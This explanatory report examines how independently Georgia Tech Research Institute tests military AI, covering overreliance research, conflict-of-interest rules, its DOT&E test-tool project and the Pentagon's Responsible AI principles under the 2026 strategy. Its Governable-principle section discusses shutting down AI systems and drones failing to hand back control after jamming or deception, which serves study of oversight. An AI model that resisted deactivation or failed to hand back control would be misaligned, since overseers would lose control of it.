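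Earlier studies also found that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance and can increase it, according to the review in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

Some explanations do prevent people from blindly accepting a model's advice, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that they do so only when they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. An image with the hands and water highlighted would meet this condition, because anyone can quickly see that the classifier isn't using the fish. A claim to know the closest exit doesn't meet it, because nobody can check the claim in a smoke-filled hallway.

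By this standard, GTRI's counterfactual demonstrations look the most promising for operators. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites work in which explanations helped people by showing them how the model's reasoning differed from their own. Showing operators a rejected route could do the same. Uncertainty estimates could tell an operator which answers to check, if the estimates are accurate. Introspection is probably more useful to engineers, who have time to study a network. GTRI has not published a test of any of the three on operators.

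In the smoke experiment, only an error during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot. Robinette and colleagues concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. To indicate a malfunction, a robot must first detect it, which is the same problem as estimating uncertainty.

Another remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. This gives them something to compare with its advice, but it takes time. Inman wants to use as little of an operator's time as possible, and in an emergency there may be no time for this step.

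## How independent is GTRI, and how does its work fit the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles?

An operator who has no time to check a model's advice depends on whoever tested the model beforehand. Testers are usually most credible when they are independent, meaning they neither built the system nor gain if it passes. On the website for its Army contract, GTRI advertises "Unbiased Testing & Analysis" and calls itself an "objective partner" that "seamlessly integrates with Government teams". A tester who works closely with a team learns more about its system but may also find it harder to fail the system.

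### Independent of whom?

The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) requires a UARC to work in the public interest, stay free of real or perceived conflicts of interest, and have a conflicts policy that covers both the organization and its staff. GTRI belongs to a public university and has no shareholders, so no owner profits when a weapon passes its tests. In return for following these rules, a UARC can see government and company data that ordinary contractors can't. This matters for AI because an evaluator may need a developer's training data and code, which the developer wouldn't want to show a competitor. The guide is thirteen years old, but GTRI still describes its obligations in almost the same words.

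The guide calls UARCs "honest brokers, answerable only to their DoD customers". That makes them independent of industry but not of the Pentagon. Suppose the office that manages a new drone hires GTRI to test it. GTRI has no stake in the manufacturer, but the office wants the drone in service on time and may decide whether to hire GTRI again. GTRI would be more independent if its customer were the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which doesn't manage weapons programs and has to report to Congress every year.

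The Pentagon justifies awarding UARCs contracts without competition on the grounds that long relationships are valuable, and that UARCs must maintain essential skills and are restricted in competing with industry. Such contracts may make it easier to deliver bad news, since a rival can't win the next contract by promising a more favorable report. But they also leave GTRI reliant on a customer it couldn't easily replace. The main safeguard is a review every five years of the UARC's performance, costs and freedom from conflicts of interest. GTRI's primary sponsor, the same Army center that set up its UARC contract, conducts this review.

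How far sponsors control what GTRI publishes is harder to assess. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes a Pentagon-funded project in which GTRI took part, and lists one workshop summary as still under review by the Pentagon office that clears documents for release. There is good reason for such reviews, because an enemy would want to know the conditions in which a weapon fails. But they also mean that outsiders can't tell whether a system passed its tests or its failures are being kept secret.

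GTRI also builds military systems, including its AI pilot for the AlphaDogfight Trials and the autonomous launcher it is now integrating for the Army. The Pentagon allows this, but it generally forbids UARCs to compete with industry for development or production work that draws on expertise from their noncompetitive contracts, unless it waives the rule. UARCs must also refuse work that would create an actual or apparent conflict of interest. By that standard, GTRI couldn't independently evaluate its own launcher. Evaluating a rival launcher would also be awkward, because GTRI might gain if the rival failed. A UARC has to document how it screens work for industry, but the guide doesn't require it to publish the results.

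### Seventeen approved subjects

The Pentagon approves each UARC for particular subjects, called core competencies, and every UARC contract must be consistent with them. GTRI's *Core Competencies* lists seventeen, shortened here:

1. Missile sensors, guidance and control, from basic research to advanced development
2. Tools for measuring and analyzing natural and man-made environments
3. Materials and electronics manufacturing for missiles
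4. Compact electronics for signal processing, automatic target recognition and guidance
5. Photonic (light-based) components for radar control
6. Modeling of threat systems
7. Modeling of how weapons and sensors interact
8. Analysis of systems' vulnerabilities, and development of counter-countermeasures
9. Modeling of a missile's final approach to its target
10. Real-time simulation of major Army missile systems, including simulation with real hardware
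11. Independent evaluation, modeling and testing of ballistic missile defense radars
12. Adaptive digital beamforming, a way of steering radar beams, for missile defense
13. Prototype hardware for missile defense
14. Databases, networks, software engineering and telecommunications
15. Simulations of infrared missiles
16. Decisions about sustaining equipment, and secure communications
17. Cyber operations, including rapid development of tools for attack and defense

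No entry mentions AI, though automatic target recognition often uses it today. The phrase "independent evaluation" appears only in the entry on missile defense radars. GTRI also groups the competencies, listing missile sensors, weapon-sensor modeling and prototype hardware under autonomous systems, and missile simulation and radar evaluation under test and evaluation. No entry appears in both groups.

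This doesn't bar GTRI from testing AI. The list dates from the founding of the UARC in the 1990s, and GTRI considers it broad enough to cover the vast majority of its government work. Software engineering alone could cover a good deal of AI. But the list explicitly includes independent evaluation only for radars, not for AI.

### Test tools and verdicts

The project that Freeman and colleagues describe is the clearest public example of GTRI working on AI testing for an independent office. That office, DOT&E, has sponsored the project since September 2022, and the AI work falls under contract WRT-1071. Virginia Tech led the project, and the AI testing team came from Virginia Tech, GTRI and the University of Arizona. GTRI had five people on the project in the first year and six in the second.

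In the first year the team surveyed more than 200 papers on testing AI. It found that researchers had concentrated on testing during development and paid much less attention to later stages, when a model becomes part of a larger system and goes into use. The team also wrote a framework for judging risk over a system's life and recommended that the Pentagon use it when drafting policy.

GTRI's most visible contribution was an April 2023 briefing to DOT&E, in which GTRI engineer Jennifer Sharpe spoke about describing learning systems in SysML, a standard language for engineering diagrams. In the second year, the project tried this on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers converted the network's file into a readable list of its parts, then began a library of SysML elements to represent them. They hope eventually to generate test cases automatically from such diagrams.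 *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) describes the library as unfinished. It doesn't usually specify which institution did which study, so GTRI's share of the second year's work is unclear.

All of this work is on test tools. Neither report includes a judgment on whether a developer's AI system is fit for a particular use. The published examples use handwritten digits, aircraft images and simulated driving, not a weapon awaiting approval. AVIA came closer to such a judgment because it tested software that other engineers had written, but GTRI hasn't published AVIA's findings.

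GTRI may have given verdicts privately. The Pentagon says the supporting tasks UARCs do most often include writing technical evaluations when it is choosing between contractors and helping to rate a contractor's performance afterward. Such evaluations normally stay inside the government, so the lack of a published verdict is weak evidence that none exists.

### What would count as evidence for each principle?

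In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, which apply to both combat and non-combat uses. The official text is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said teams would use the principles to guide testing. But they are broad, and none sets a score that a system must reach to pass.

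The **Responsible** principle requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. Because it applies to people, the test has to include them. Testers could give operators some wrong recommendations and count how many the operators catch. GTRI's trust studies are its most directly relevant work, though their published results come from volunteers, not military operators.

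Under its **Equitable** principle, the Pentagon promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". To check this, testers need separate error rates for different groups of people and different conditions, because an average can hide a large gap. Suppose a system that looks for armed people wrongly flags 2% of the unarmed people in a test. If 90% of the unarmed people come from one region and the system flags 1% of that group, it must be flagging 11% of the rest.

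WRT-1071 produced CODEX, a tool that can help by showing which combinations of conditions are rare in a dataset and whether a model does worse on them. The researchers found signs that models do worse on rare combinations, especially when the data are very unbalanced, but the relationship wasn't clear. CODEX's named developers are all from Virginia Tech. GTRI's closest work is its method for damping overused features, which could remove one cause of bias, but GTRI has published no error rates by group to show that it does.

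The **traceable** principle requires that the people involved understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. A second team could test this by using the records to rebuild the model and explain a past mistake. Several GTRI projects would help, including AVIA's tap points, its work on neural-network introspection for the NSA, and its platform for repeatable training and testing. However, a program office may never ask for this evidence. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software and found that the core rules gave weak or no direction on tracing models, managing training data and deciding when to retrain.

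Under the **Reliable** principle, each AI system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. AVIA's simulations and GTRI's work on operating ranges both serve this principle. An experiment in WRT-1071 shows how testers can find the limits of an operating range. The researchers trained 31 models to detect aircraft in images, each time leaving out images with a different condition, such as one type of terrain. If a model trained without desert images does worse on them, its users need to know that terrain affects its performance.

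Terrain, time of day and image resolution significantly affected all three measures of performance, and season only one. A random label that the researchers included as a check had no significant effect. Leaving out combinations of conditions soon requires too many models to be practical. The method also assesses a model at only one point in time, whereas the principle requires testing for as long as the system is in use.

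The **Governable** principle requires that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. Testers could provoke bad behavior and time the shutdown, then repeat the test while jamming the radio link. In WRT-1071, researchers worked out how a drone might fail to hand back control safely after jamming, deception of its sensors or a lost connection. Each chain of events could become a test scenario. The researchers called the study a rough sketch, and people at Virginia Tech wrote the related paper.

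GTRI's public work offers less on stopping unintended behavior once a system is in use. AVIA is designed to find such behavior before a ship sails. Even with an off switch, someone has to decide to use it, and the dark-room trial suggests that people may not.

### Do the principles still apply?

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have repealed the five principles, but it has changed much of the policy around them. The 2020 announcement now carries a banner marking it as part of a historical collection and warning that some information may be outdated, though this may only reflect the page's age.

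The AI strategy of January 9, 2026 is more important. In it the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave "Responsible AI" a different emphasis: "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for objectivity. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts, so suppliers can't forbid lawful military uses.

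Hegseth did not name or withdraw the five principles, but he ordered the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. That could affect the documents that put the principles into practice. Lugo and Davis listed two of these documents, a Responsible AI strategy and a toolkit, as supplemental guidance in November 2025, before the order.

The "any lawful use" clause determines what a supplier may forbid, but it doesn't settle whether a system is reliable or can be shut down. The clause has caused a serious dispute. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

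Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to eliminate. Hegseth's list of blockers doesn't include responsible AI, but it does include test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and data sharing.

Ethical principles have a firmer basis in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 to add principles that new weapons programs must follow, according to Breaking Defense. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that revision as the latest. On June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, or whether the new text keeps the ethical principles.

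How the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons matters for testing as well as ethics. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, recommended tighter definitions. Some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A new policy could therefore let troops use such a weapon in a new way without any change to the weapon, and testers would need to have covered that use beforehand.

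### Faster fielding or weaker testing?

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and feedback from operators within days. In a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers in test and evaluation "operational risks". A new board can waive requirements that slow AI down, but not those set by law.

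In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade made a more moderate case, arguing for combining contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests, which have traditionally been separate. This would avoid repetition and reveal faults while they are cheaper to fix. Weiss and her GTRI colleagues made a similar argument in 2009. Quade also wrote that DOT&E had kept its objectivity and independence.

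But DOT&E has fewer people to do the work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant. Quade doesn't mention the cuts in the introduction to the annual report. Combined testing also relies more on data from contractors, who gain when their systems pass, and a smaller office is less able to check those data.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised a related worry in a June letter first reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked how Hegseth would limit the risks to troops and allies if the new directive compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. He wrote within ten days of the president ordering the update, so his letter is a warning rather than evidence that the new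 rules weakened testing.

WRT-1071 partly supports both sides. Its researchers spoke to staff at facilities that test electronic-warfare equipment, which increasingly uses AI. The facilities were booked all year, and most test campaigns lasted a few weeks and allowed only a couple of thousand runs. Some developers doubted that the facilities were realistic enough, and all three programs the researchers consulted had moved or were moving to flight tests. So Hegseth has a point that the existing system is slow, but the researchers wanted more capacity at the facilities and better-designed tests, and they warned that flight tests alone are less rigorous.

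The Pentagon has also looked for ways to test faster. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a system that would check each new model against mission-specific benchmarks when it comes out, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). They also wanted to measure whether people and AI achieve more together than either does alone. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the system should simulate failing networks, attack models automatically with hostile prompts, and let experts assess operators' workload. If it works, it could make a 30-day schedule much safer. It would help less in showing that a commander can shut down a weapon in the field, because that has to be tested with the actual weapon and commander.

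GTRI's main public accounts of its AI testing predate the 2026 strategy, so they don't show that it supports either side. The changes could still affect its independence. A smaller DOT&E may need more outside help, and Quade named universities among its partners, so GTRI might do more testing for an office that has no weapon to promote. If program offices take over the work instead, more of GTRI's testing will be for customers with their own weapons to promote.
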